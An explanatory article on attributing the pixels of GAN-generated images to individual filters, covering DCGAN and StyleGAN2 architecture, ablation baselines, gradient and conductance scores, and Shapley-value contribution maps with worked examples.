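# Crediting the pixels of a generated image to the filters inside the generator

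## How does a generator made of filters produce a picture?

Filter attribution measures how much each filter inside an image generator adds to, or takes from, each pixel of the picture. A filter is a set of learned weights that the network applies at every position of a grid of numbers, together with the new grid that results. Convolutional generators contain hundreds or thousands of filters. Programmers don't assign them roles, but researchers report filters for eyes, hair or teeth. Filter attribution can test such reports, and people also use it to edit pictures and to find parts that a network doesn't need.

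Most of the evidence comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator, G, turns a vector of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the training photographs rather than from the generator. Training alternates between them: one update makes the discriminator better at separating real images from generated ones, and the next changes the generator so that the discriminator gives its images a higher probability of being real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on one quantity:

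$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here x is a real image and E stands for an average. Updates to the discriminator push the quantity up, and updates to the generator push it down. In theory, training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every image, though real training runs do not always get that far. Training uses no labels such as "eye". The generator's weights change only in response to the discriminator's output for whole images, so a filter tied to eyes is a by-product of making faces look real.

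Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over tens or hundreds of steps, have overtaken GANs in quality and variety, according to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026). GANs remain useful for studying filters because they make the whole picture in a single pass through one stack of layers, so an experimenter can change one filter and look for the effect in the pixels. The newest GANs may have no such filters. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) describes one built on a transformer, the architecture behind language models.

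### One image, layer by layer

The standard convolutional design is the DCGAN, introduced in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015). *DCGAN Tutorial* (Inkawhich, 2018) explains line by line a small version that turns 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of a face. This version has five layers and 963 filters. The last two columns below are calculated from the layer settings.

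| Layer | Filters | Size of each filter's output | Weights in one filter | Pixels that one output number can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 4 × 4 | 1,600 | up to 46 × 46 |
| 2 | 256 | 8 × 8 | 8,192 | up to 22 × 22 |
| 3 | 128 | 16 × 16 | 4,096 | up to 10 × 10 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 × 32 | 2,048 | up to 4 × 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 64 × 64 | 1,024 | 1 |

An activation map is the grid of numbers that one filter outputs for one image. Layer 1 produces 512 activation maps, each four cells wide and four high, for a total of 8,192 numbers that do not yet resemble a picture.

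Layer 2 enlarges these grids by transposed convolution. Each of the 16 numbers in a 4 × 4 map multiplies a kernel, a 4 × 4 block of weights, to give a 4 × 4 patch. The layer places the patches on a larger grid, shifting them by two cells for each step along the original map, and adds the values where patches overlap. The result is a 10 × 10 grid, which the layer trims by one cell on every edge to get an 8 × 8 map. An ordinary convolution with the same settings reduces an 8 × 8 map to 4 × 4. Radford and colleagues called the operation "fractionally-strided convolution" and objected to "deconvolution", the name some papers use.

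A filter in layer 2 does this for all 512 incoming maps at once. It has a separate kernel for each of them, hence its 8,192 weights, and it adds the 512 results into one new map. For filter j, the value at position p is

$$a_j(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\mathrm{BN}_j\Big(\sum_i \sum_q a_i(q)\, k_{ij}(p, q)\Big)\Big)$$

where $a_i(q)$ is the number at position q on incoming map i, and $k_{ij}(p,q)$ is the kernel weight that links it to position p on the new map. BN is batch normalisation, which rescales the map to a standard average and spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Layers 3 and 4 repeat the procedure with fewer filters and larger grids.

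Layer 5 has three filters, one each for red, green and blue. Each filter combines all 64 maps from layer 4, and a function called tanh squeezes the sums into values between −1 and 1, which the computer displays as colour. Away from the edges, the red value of one pixel uses four neighbouring numbers from each of the 64 maps, which makes 256 products in total.

Before tanh, the picture is therefore an exact sum of 64 partial pictures, one for each map in layer 4. If every layer worked this way, we could credit pixels to filters by simple addition, but ReLU prevents this. Suppose that one incoming map adds 3 to a cell and another subtracts 2, with nothing else feeding the cell. Leaving normalisation aside, the filter passes on 1. The first map alone would have produced 3 and the second alone 0, which do not add up to 1. A filter's contribution therefore depends on the other filters, and the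 output of a filter in layer 1 goes through three more layers with ReLU before it reaches the colour layer.

As the last column of the table shows, one number on a layer 1 map can alter pixels across most of the face, while one number on a layer 4 map reaches a patch of 4 × 4 pixels. A layer 4 filter can still affect the whole picture, because its map covers all of it, but only in small pieces.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) analyses a face generator that follows the same plan on a larger scale. The generator has six transposed-convolution layers and 1,987 filters, a total consistent with layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 128, 64 and 3 filters. Some authors call filters "units", "channels" or "neurons".

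### How StyleGAN2 differs

Much of the later work uses StyleGAN2, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) presented in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. Its random vector does not go in at the bottom of the stack. The convolutions start from a 4 × 4 grid of learned constants, the same for every image. A separate network converts z into a second vector, w, of 512 numbers, and at each convolution a learned transformation converts w into one number for every incoming activation map. This number is the style, and it scales the map. Since scaling a map has the same effect as scaling the kernel that multiplies it, Karras and colleagues put the style $s_i$ straight into the weights and then divided by their overall size:

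$$k''_{ij} = \frac{s_i\, k_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i} s_i^2 \,\lVert k_{ij}\rVert^2}}$$

In StyleGAN2, one number per map, called a style, sets how strongly that map counts, and it differs for each image. A DCGAN has no comparable control. Doubling a single style raises the share of its map in the mixture and lowers the share of all the others. Doubling every style changes nothing, because the factor of two cancels. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, counted 6,048 styles for activation maps in the version that makes 1024 × 1024 pixel images, and another 3,040 for the layers that convert maps to colour.

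StyleGAN2 has a colour layer at each of nine resolutions, from 4 × 4 up to 1024 × 1024. Each layer turns the feature maps at its resolution into a red, green and blue image. The generator enlarges the coarser images and adds all nine together to produce the final picture.

Because the final picture is the sum of the colour layers' outputs, Karras and colleagues could measure how much each resolution contributes. They generated images from 1,024 random vectors, took the standard deviation of the pixel values from each colour layer, and expressed it as a share of the total. They expected the finest resolution to contribute most by the end of training, but it did not, and the generator was in effect producing sharpened 512 × 512 images. When they doubled the number of activation maps in the layers from 64 × 64 upwards, the finest layers' share rose. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which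 measures how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 3.31 to 2.84 on faces.

This method attributes the picture to whole layers. It was good enough to find a fault in the design, but it is rough because the standard deviation measures only what a filter contributes through the colour layer at its own resolution. A filter at 16 × 16 also shapes the picture through every later layer, since the maps at 1024 × 1024 are computed from all the coarser ones.

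### Why a generator's filter does not detect anything

Most of the vocabulary for describing filters comes from work on classifiers, networks that take an image and return a label. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines both a classifier and a generator. The classifier sorts photographs into scene types such as "airfield" and "ski resort". Filter 150 in its last convolutional layer gives high outputs on airplanes, even though the training labels named only scenes. The photograph exists before the network runs, so "it detects airplanes" is a reasonable description, and Bau and colleagues checked it by feeding in new photographs with and without airplanes.

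The generator that Bau and colleagues studied makes pictures of kitchens from 512 random numbers, using 15 convolutional layers. Its filter 381 gives high outputs where lamp shades will appear. There is no picture yet when the filter runs, so it has no lamp shade to detect. Bau and colleagues instead describe the filter as part of the computation that renders the object. Similarly, when a generator makes a face, an activation map can show at most that a filter is active where an eye will appear.

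If a filter's activation map lines up with lamp shades, the filter may be helping to draw them. Alternatively, earlier layers may have already determined where the lamp goes and passed this on to many later filters, some of which have no effect on the lamp shade. The activation map can look identical in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to change the filter's output, for example by setting it to zero, and see whether the lamp shade changes.

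Explaining a generator also works in the opposite direction from explaining a classifier, where a heat map over the image marks the pixels that caused a decision. A generator's pixels are the result, and the causes are inside the network.

### Other things called attribution

Papers on generated images use "attribution" for at least four different questions. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines three of them, in which the credit goes to input features, training data or internal components.

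Feature attribution scores the parts of a model's input by how much they affect the output. In a classic method for image classifiers, the experimenter covers regions of a photograph with grey squares and records how the prediction changes. A GAN's input is a list of 100 random numbers. Scoring those numbers might be useful, but it would not show which part of the network produced an eye in the generated image.

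Data attribution looks for the training images responsible for an output. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) worked out how much a generated picture would have changed if any one training image, or all the images of one person or one artist, had been missing. They trained 24 sets of diffusion models on between 256 and 162,770 images, and the largest change they could cause this way shrank as the training set grew. With enough data, a picture often can't be attributed to any single image or artist. It is still the output of particular filters, though, and those can be examined one by one.

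Source attribution is the forensic task of identifying which model made a given picture. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes the fingerprints that a model's architecture and processing leave in its images. Closed-set methods choose among known generators, while open-set methods also handle images from unknown ones. Karras and colleagues use "attribution" in this sense. They searched for a vector w from which StyleGAN2 would reproduce a given image. The search reproduced the network's own pictures almost perfectly but left clear differences for real photographs, so it could link a picture to the network that made it. The search gives no information about individual filters.

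Component attribution credits an output to the parts of the network that computed it, which can be single neurons, whole layers or, in this case, filters. Zhang and colleagues write it as a score $\gamma_k(x)$ for component k. When the output is one number, such as the probability of a label, the score is also one number. The small face generator outputs 12,288 numbers, three colour values for each of 4,096 pixels, and a filter may brighten some of them and darken others. Its score therefore has to be an array of the same shape as the picture, with a positive or negative entry for every colour value.

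## What changes in the picture when one filter is switched off?

The simplest way to fill in such an array is to make the same picture twice. Run the generator on a random vector z and keep the image. Then force filter j to output zero everywhere, leave all the other weights alone, run the generator on the same z, and subtract the second image from the first:

$$D_j(z) = G(z) - G_{-j}(z)$$

Let $G_{-j}$ be the generator with filter j switched off. Subtracting its image from the original gives the difference image, which has one value for each colour of each pixel. A positive red value means that the filter adds red to that pixel, and a negative one means that the pixel turns redder when the filter is switched off. If all three values are positive, the filter brightens the pixel.

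Dixit and colleagues switch filters off by setting their output to zero. Their contribution maps average many differences between the picture with a filter on and the picture with it off, most of them taken while other filters are off too. The difference image is the special case in which every other filter stays on.

Switching off one filter shows exactly what changes without it, but doesn't divide the picture among the filters. In the earlier example, a cell receives 3 from one map and −2 from another and outputs 1 after ReLU. Switching off the first map lowers the output from 1 to 0, a credit of +1. Switching off the second raises it from 1 to 3, a credit of −2. The credits add up to −1, although the cell outputs +1. Credits can also fail to add up when filters are redundant, since removing either one alone may change nothing.

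### What should replace the filter's output?

Zero is only one choice of baseline, the value that stands for "the filter is absent", and its effect depends on where it is applied. If an experimenter zeroes the filter's output before batch normalisation, the learned shift turns the zero into another constant, which may still be nonzero after ReLU. Zeroing the activation map after ReLU avoids this.

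Another baseline replaces each cell of the filter's map with that cell's average over many generated images. The difference image then shows what is particular to this picture. A filter that outputs the same map for every face gets a blank difference image, even if every face depends on it.

A third option is to use the filter's output from another image. The experimenter runs the generator on a second random vector, saves the map of filter j, and inserts it while generating the first image. Averaging the results over many second vectors is not the same as inserting the filter's mean output, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out for language models. Suppose a later filter computes max(0, a − 1), where a is the output of filter j, and a is 0 in half of the images and 3 in the other half. Inserting the mean, 1.5, gives 0.5. Inserting 0 and 3 in turn gives 0 and 2, which average to 1.

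Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, used this kind of swap on image generators. They generated pairs of images, moved the output of a chosen group of filters from one to the other, and averaged the absolute change at each pixel over many pairs. Without the absolute value, the changes from a filter that lightens hair in one face and darkens it in the next would cancel out. The resulting map, which also averages over the three colours, shows where the filters affect the image but not whether they raise or lower pixel values.

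### Why zero can disturb the later layers

Suppose filter j's output, a, is about 10 in every face, and training has adjusted a filter in the next layer to this, so that it computes max(0, a + r − 10), where r comes from the other filters. With a = 10 and r = 2, it outputs 2. If a is set to zero, it outputs max(0, −8) = 0. Everything that r contributed disappears, and the difference image credits it to filter j, which carried no information about this face. Replacing a with its mean instead of zero would have changed nothing.

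*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the damage done by the replacement value itself, which may give false information about the input or clash with what the other components supply. When it clashes, later layers receive combinations that never occurred in training, which they were not trained to handle. To estimate the share of spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least harm. Any constant deletes all information about the particular input, so any harm another baseline does beyond this minimum must be spoofing.

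They tried this on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences it has to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did and 33.0% of what the mean did. So most of the damage from zeroing came from the disturbance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), also on language models, still uses zero for its main experiments, but calls it "an arbitrary value to the model" and repeats the experiments with the mean as a check.

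It is less clear how far this carries over to image networks. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two baselines in convolutional classifiers of small photographs and found that replacing a filter's output with zero did significantly less damage than replacing it with the mean. A plausible reason is that ReLU often produces zeros, whereas an average map can be a blur that no single image produces.

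In image generators, the effect of setting part of an activation map to zero seems to depend on whether zero is a usual value for that part. Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, used 30,000 random vectors to count how often each cell of StyleGAN2's activation maps is above zero. They then took 1,300 faces with visible flaws, which had an FID of 48.9, and zeroed cells in three early layers. Zeroing active cells that are above zero in at most 30% of images removed many flaws and lowered the FID to 29.6. Zeroing cells that are above zero in more than 70% of images made whole faces collapse and raised the FID to 155.1. Choi and colleagues conclude that the frequently active cells build the basic structure of a face. They may be right, but the faces may also have collapsed because zero is an unusual value for these cells,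 and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

The effect also depends on how many filters are switched off. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, zeroed 20 randomly chosen filters in a generator of indoor or outdoor scenes, and the FID barely changed, from 43.16 to 43.17. FID compares whole collections of images, so individual pictures may still have changed, but they did not become less realistic on average. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found that the FID rose steeply as they zeroed more filters in one layer. To keep more of the picture, they turned suspect filters down instead of off. A difference image is therefore more reliable for one filter than for hundreds.

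Borrowing a value from another image doesn't remove the problem either, because each filter's output may be ordinary while the combination is not. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric proof. Suppose that the outputs of two filters, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. Combining the first filter's output from one image with the second's from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Such a departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but misleading if it triggers computations that normal inputs never use.

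In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether the misleading cases can be recognised. In four language models, they planted pathways that were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so they knew which interventions worked only through a planted pathway. On one of their two tasks, two common measures of how far an altered activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying these interventions. An intervention can therefore mislead even when the replacement value looks normal. How often the problem arises without planted pathways is uncertain. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of it, but in one experiment on the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did.

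### The last layer, where the sum is exact

For the filters just below the colour layer, nobody needs to switch anything off. In a DCGAN, the red, green or blue value c of pixel p is

$$x_c(p) = \tanh\Big(\sum_i \sum_q a_i(q)\, k_{ic}(p, q)\Big)$$

where i runs over the 64 maps of layer 4. The inner sum over q is the contribution of map i before tanh. These contributions add up exactly because Radford and colleagues left batch normalisation out of the output layer, after finding that using it in every layer made training unstable. With all 64 maps at zero the sum is zero, and the picture is a uniform mid-grey, since the colour scale runs from −1 to 1.

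Because of ReLU, the exact sum covers only 64 of the 963 filters in the small face generator. The sum can also mislead, because it may give a layer 4 filter full credit for the bright pixels of a tooth even though layer 1 or 2 had already determined where the mouth goes and whether it is open.

Even here, tanh makes it hard to divide the finished colour value between the maps. Suppose two maps feed one colour value, with map A contributing 2 and map B contributing 1. The sum is 3, so the colour value is tanh(3) = 0.995, almost the maximum. The table gives each map's credit under four methods. The last two rows use gradients, which are explained below.

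| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum, before tanh | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Switching off one map at a time | 0.233 | 0.031 | 0.264 |
| Gradient times output | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Conductance, with both maps growing from zero | 0.663 | 0.332 | 0.995 |

Switching off filter A leaves a sum of 1, and tanh(1) is 0.762, so the pixel stays fairly bright. It loses about 30 steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. By this measure, A matters more than seven times as much as B, although it contributes only twice as much to the sum.

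### Small changes, and many small changes

The gradient of a pixel with respect to a filter's output gives the rate at which the pixel changes when the output changes very slightly. A filter outputs a whole grid of numbers, so there is one such rate for every cell. Multiplying each by the cell's value and adding them up gives one number per colour value:

$$g_j(p) = \sum_q a_j(q)\, \frac{\partial x(p)}{\partial a_j(q)}$$

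The gradient method measures how fast a pixel would change if someone scaled a filter's entire map up or down by a small percentage. It never forces the network into an unusual state. Wu and colleagues use gradient maps to study StyleGAN2's styles.

A gradient can understate or overstate the effect of removing a filter. In the table, the tanh curve is almost flat at 3, so map A gets a gradient credit of 0.020, but removing it has an effect of 0.233. If a filter outputs a = 1.1 and the next step computes max(0, a − 1), removing the filter changes the result by only 0.1. The gradient is 1, so gradient times output gives a credit of 1.1, eleven times too large.

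Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, replaces the single small change with a long series of them. It starts from a baseline input and moves in a straight line to the actual input. At every step it multiplies the change in the filter's output by the gradient of the result at that point, and then it adds up all the steps. Dhamdhere and colleagues worked with classifiers, whose output is a single score. Applied to one colour value of a generated picture, with a baseline vector z′, their definition becomes

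$$C_j(p) = \int_0^1 \sum_q \frac{\partial x(p)}{\partial a_j(q)}\, \frac{d a_j(q)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha \quad \text{along } z' + \alpha(z - z')$$

Suppose a function returns a filter's output unchanged up to 1, and returns 1 for anything larger. If the filter's output grows from 0 to 2, the gradient at the end is zero, but conductance gives the filter a credit of 1 because it also counts the first half of the path, where the gradient was 1. The conductances of all the filters in a layer add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline, which is why the last row of the table adds up to 0.995.

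Conductance needs a baseline input, z′, which is hard to choose for a generator. A classifier can start from a black photograph, which contains nothing to classify, but a generator turns every vector into some picture, including the vector of zeros. Conductance therefore divides the difference between two pictures among the filters, and the division depends on z′. A filter whose output stays constant along the path from z′ to the actual input gets zero credit, even if switching it off would ruin the generated face.

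Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores of a filter's importance with the effect of removing that filter from an image classifier, using 100 photographs. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times output, 0.79 for conductance and only 0.07 for the strength of the filter's output alone. They warn that the comparison favours the gradient, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. The low correlation for output strength is more useful here, because it means a strongly active filter need not matter much.

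Gradients can also be accumulated along a path through the network's weights. In *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) started with a network that could enlarge photographs but not remove blur or noise. They trained it further until it could do those too, then accumulated gradients along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Both ends of the path are working networks that produce a picture with the same content, so "absent" clearly means the network before it learned the skill. When they masked the 1% of filters with the highest scores for blur, the network stopped removing blur but still removed noise. The scores measure each filter's share in reducing the overall error, not its effect on individual pixels.

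### Removing windows from bedrooms

In 2015, Radford and colleagues tried switching off filters in a DCGAN that made pictures of bedrooms, to see whether it could generate the rooms without windows.

Radford and colleagues took 150 generated bedrooms and drew 52 boxes by hand around windows. They then fitted a logistic regression to the activation maps of the second-highest convolutional layer. This formula takes a weighted sum of the filters' outputs at one position and converts it into the probability that the position lies on a window. Positions inside the boxes served as examples of windows, and random positions from the same images served as examples of everything else. The 200 filters with weights above zero counted as window filters. The researchers then generated new random bedrooms both with these filters' maps intact and with the maps removed at every position.

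Most windows disappeared. In some pictures nothing obvious replaced them, and in others the generator produced something similar-looking, such as a door or a mirror. The layout of the rooms stayed much the same, but the pictures got worse. Radford and colleagues took this as a sign that the generator represents objects separately from the arrangement of the scene.

A difference image is harder to interpret when the remaining filters draw something new in place of what was removed. If a mirror replaces a window, subtracting the new picture from the original gives window minus mirror. Some of the values then come from the mirror and are weak evidence of what the removed filters had contributed.

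The experiment also leaves open which filters produced the windows. The regression selected every filter with a positive weight, however small, and a filter whose output correlates with windows need not cause them. Because all 200 filters were dropped at once, the result doesn't show whether dropping ten of them would have been enough. Radford and colleagues did not drop 200 other filters for comparison, so the loss of quality, and perhaps some of the loss of windows, may come from setting so many maps to zero. They judged the result by eye and did not count windows.

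Bau and colleagues returned to windows three years later with generators for five kinds of scene. In each generator, they chose only 20 filters by their effect on the picture, set them to zero, and measured how many window pixels were left. Most of the windows disappeared from conference rooms. Windows in bedrooms were hard to remove, and in some scenes they only shrank or were replaced by similar-looking objects such as paintings. Bau and colleagues suspect that bedroom windows were harder to remove because nearly every bedroom in the training photographs has one, so the generator never learned to make a bedroom without a window.

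## How can credit for a pixel be divided among filters that work together?

Switching off one filter at a time can assign too little or too much total credit for a pixel. Two toy pixels show these errors, each depending on two filters, a and b, which output 1 when on and 0 when off. The first pixel has the value min(1, a + b), the smaller of 1 and the sum, so either filter can light it alone and the two act as backups. The second has the value a × b, so it lights only when both filters are on, and the two act as partners. Each pixel has the value 1 when both filters are on.

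Removing filter a from the backup pixel changes nothing, because filter b still lights it, and vice versa. The removal scores therefore add up to 0, even though the pixel is fully lit. Removing either filter from the partner pixel turns it dark, so each filter scores 1 and the total is 2, twice the pixel's value.

An alternative is to start with both filters off, switch them on one after the other, and credit each with the change it makes. In the backup pixel, the first filter switched on gets 1 and the second gets 0, and in the partner pixel the credits are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each filter one half in both pixels. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

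| Pixel | Removal scores of a and b | Total | Shapley values of a and b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b), backups | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| a × b, partners | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |

Shapley values add up to the right total, but two filters each get a credit of one half whether either can produce the pixel alone or both are needed. Deleting one filter leaves the pixel unchanged in the first case and destroys it in the second, so a credit of one half doesn't predict the effect of deleting a filter.

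With a third filter, the credits differ. Let the pixel be c × min(1, a + b), so that a and b still back each other up but nothing appears without c. Three filters can turn on in six orders.

| Order | Credit to a | Credit to b | Credit to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
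| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

In this example, a pixel lights up only when filter c and at least one of filters a and b are on. If the filters are switched on one at a time, c gets the credit whenever a or b is already on, which happens in four of the six possible orders. Removing one filter at a time would instead give a, b and c credits of 0, 0 and 1. These happen to add up to the correct total, but a and b get nothing, although the pixel goes dark when both are removed.

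The same procedure handles the two awkward cases from earlier. In one, a cell receives 3 from one map and −2 from another, and outputs 1 after ReLU. The map that contributes 3 gets a credit of 3 if it comes on first and 1 if it comes on last, so its average credit is 2. The other map's average credit is −1, and the two credits add up to the output of 1. In the other case, where the colour value is tanh(2 + 1) = 0.995, map A gets 0.599 and map B gets 0.396.

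### From brain lesions to contribution maps

The method for applying this to networks comes from brain research. Neuroscientists have long inferred what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong when it is damaged, or lesioned. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, questioned whether lesioning one part at a time is adequate even for simple nervous systems. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) then introduced multiperturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. The players are the parts of the system, and the winnings of any group are the system's performance when only those parts are intact.

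Researchers can rarely test every combination in living tissue. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) used results for 21 of the 32 combinations of five yeast genes involved in DNA repair, and for 31 of the 256 combinations of eight pairs of neurons that a worm uses to follow chemical traces, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rest. In a generator, an experimenter can switch off any set of filters and run it, so only computing time limits how many combinations can be tested.

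Dixit and colleagues applied the analysis to whole pictures. Let N be the set of all n filters, and let V(S) be the picture that the generator makes from a fixed random vector when only the filters in the set S are on. The marginal contribution of filter j to S is the picture with j on minus the picture with j off:

$$\Delta_j(S) = V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S)$$

The Shapley value averages this difference over all n! orders R, where $S_j(R)$ is the set of filters that come before j in order R:

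$$\gamma_j = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \Delta_j(S_j(R))$$

In earlier applications, V(S) was usually a single score, such as accuracy. When V(S) is an image, the subtraction and averaging apply separately to each colour value of each pixel. The result is a contribution map, which Dixit and colleagues call a Shapley Mode. They generated 32 faces at a time, so each filter's mode consists of 32 maps, one for each face.

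If the filters are turned on in a random order, filter j is equally likely to be in any position. The difference image is filter j's marginal contribution when it comes last, so with 1,987 filters it has a weight of 1/1,987, or about 0.05%, in the Shapley value. On average, 993 of the other 1,986 filters are still off when filter j is turned on.

Within one order, the contributions cancel in a chain. The picture after the first filter minus the empty picture, plus the picture after the second minus the picture after the first, and so on, leaves only the two ends:

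$$\sum_j \gamma_j = V(N) - V(\varnothing)$$

The maps therefore add up to the intact image minus the image with all filters off. In a DCGAN whose colour layer adds no constant, the image with all filters off is 0 everywhere, so the maps add up to the face. But if only some filters are players, such as the 512 filters of layer 1 in the small face generator, turning them off can leave a pattern in the colour layer, because the learned shifts in the later layers still pass constants upwards. The maps of the 512 filters would then add up to the face minus that pattern.

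### Four axioms

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total there is to share, V(N) − V(∅).
- Symmetry: two filters that make the same difference to every set of other filters get the same credit.
- Dummy player: a filter that makes no difference to any set of other filters gets 0.
- Additivity: for the sum of two games, each filter's credit is the sum of its credits in the two games.

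Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, who used Shapley values to score the filters of image classifiers, spell out why no other rule will do. Take a simple game that yields 1 if every member of some group is on and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, filters outside the group get nothing. By symmetry the members get equal credit, and by efficiency their credits add up to 1, so a group of three gets one third each. Any game at all is a weighted sum of such all-or-nothing games, and additivity then fixes every credit. With filters that are either 1 or 0, the three-filter pixel is

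$$c \times \min(1, a + b) = ac + bc - abc$$

Filter c gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and filter a gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as in the table.

Additivity also lets a researcher credit filters for some properties of a region without repeating the analysis. The average brightness of the mouth region, for example, is a weighted sum of pixel values, so a filter's credit for it is the average of its contribution map over that region. This does not work for a property that is not a weighted sum of pixels, such as whether the face is smiling. To credit filters with the smile, a researcher would have to score every partial picture for smiling and compute new Shapley values from the scores.

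### What the maps cost

Working through every order is infeasible with more than a few dozen players. Brodmann's map divides the brain into 52 regions, each of which can be intact or damaged, giving 4.5 quadrillion combinations, according to the documentation of msapy, Dixit and colleagues' software package. For 1,987 filters, the number of combinations has 599 digits.

The usual solution is to sample orders at random and average the marginal contributions. For 1,987 filters, each order takes 1,988 runs of the generator, one with every filter off and one after each filter is turned on. A thousand orders take about two million runs, whereas the 1,987 difference images together need only 1,988. Dixit and colleagues used 1,000 orders to divide credit among 256 blocks, called experts, in the language model Mixtral. This took almost nine days on one graphics processor. They do not state how many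 orders they used for the face generator.

The average over sampled orders is an unbiased estimate, but its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders. Suppose that a filter's marginal contribution to one colour value varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.02. After 1,000 orders, the standard error is about 0.0006. A colour value cannot exceed 1, so the average credit across 1,987 filters is at most about 0.0005, and the error is as large as the average credit. Strong, consistent contributions would stand out from this noise, but faint areas of a map might not be real. Adding up the maps would not reveal this error, because the credits have the correct total in every order.

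Ghorbani and Zou found a much faster estimator for a narrower question. They wanted the 100 most important of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into classes, and the game's value was its accuracy. To measure contributions, they started with the complete network and removed filters in random order, fixing each at its average output. They saved work in two ways:

- Removing about a tenth of the filters at random is enough to ruin the accuracy. Once it fell below a threshold, they stopped and counted the remaining contributions in that order as zero, which spared them more than 90% of the runs.
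- They kept a confidence interval for each filter's value and stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or clearly outside the top 100. In a smaller network this needed 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

The computation for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines. Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered the accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou had to remove about twice as many filters to ruin the network when they chose them by conductance. Shapley values also identified the filters that a particular class depends on better than removing each filter alone did. The test suits Shapley values, since it removes filters in groups and Shapley values average over groups.

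Neither shortcut carries over easily to contribution maps. Once a classifier has failed, removing more filters changes little, so the contributions that Ghorbani and Zou skipped were close to zero. A generator with most of its filters off still outputs an image, and each filter turned back on can change it. Skipping those changes would leave part of the image uncredited. The confidence intervals work because each filter has one value to rank, whereas a filter in the small face generator has 12,288. They could help a researcher who first reduces each map to one number, such as the filter's contribution to the brightness of the mouth.

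### A small network that plays Space Invaders

The effect of the extra work is easiest to see in a network small enough to understand completely. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used a network with 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It averages 337 points, against 148 for random play. They removed each neuron and each connection on its own, running 512 trials of 16 games for each removal. Then they computed Shapley values by sampling 1,000 orders of the neurons and 1,000 orders of the connections, about 70,000 different combinations in all.

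The two methods gave different results for neuron 0, whose output stands for "do nothing". Removing the neuron alone, with all of its 11 connections, hardly affected the score. Removing only the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single removal. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value among the neurons, and its connection to itself had the highest among the connections. A connection from one of the inputs to neuron 0 had a large negative Shapley value, although removing it alone had seemed harmless.

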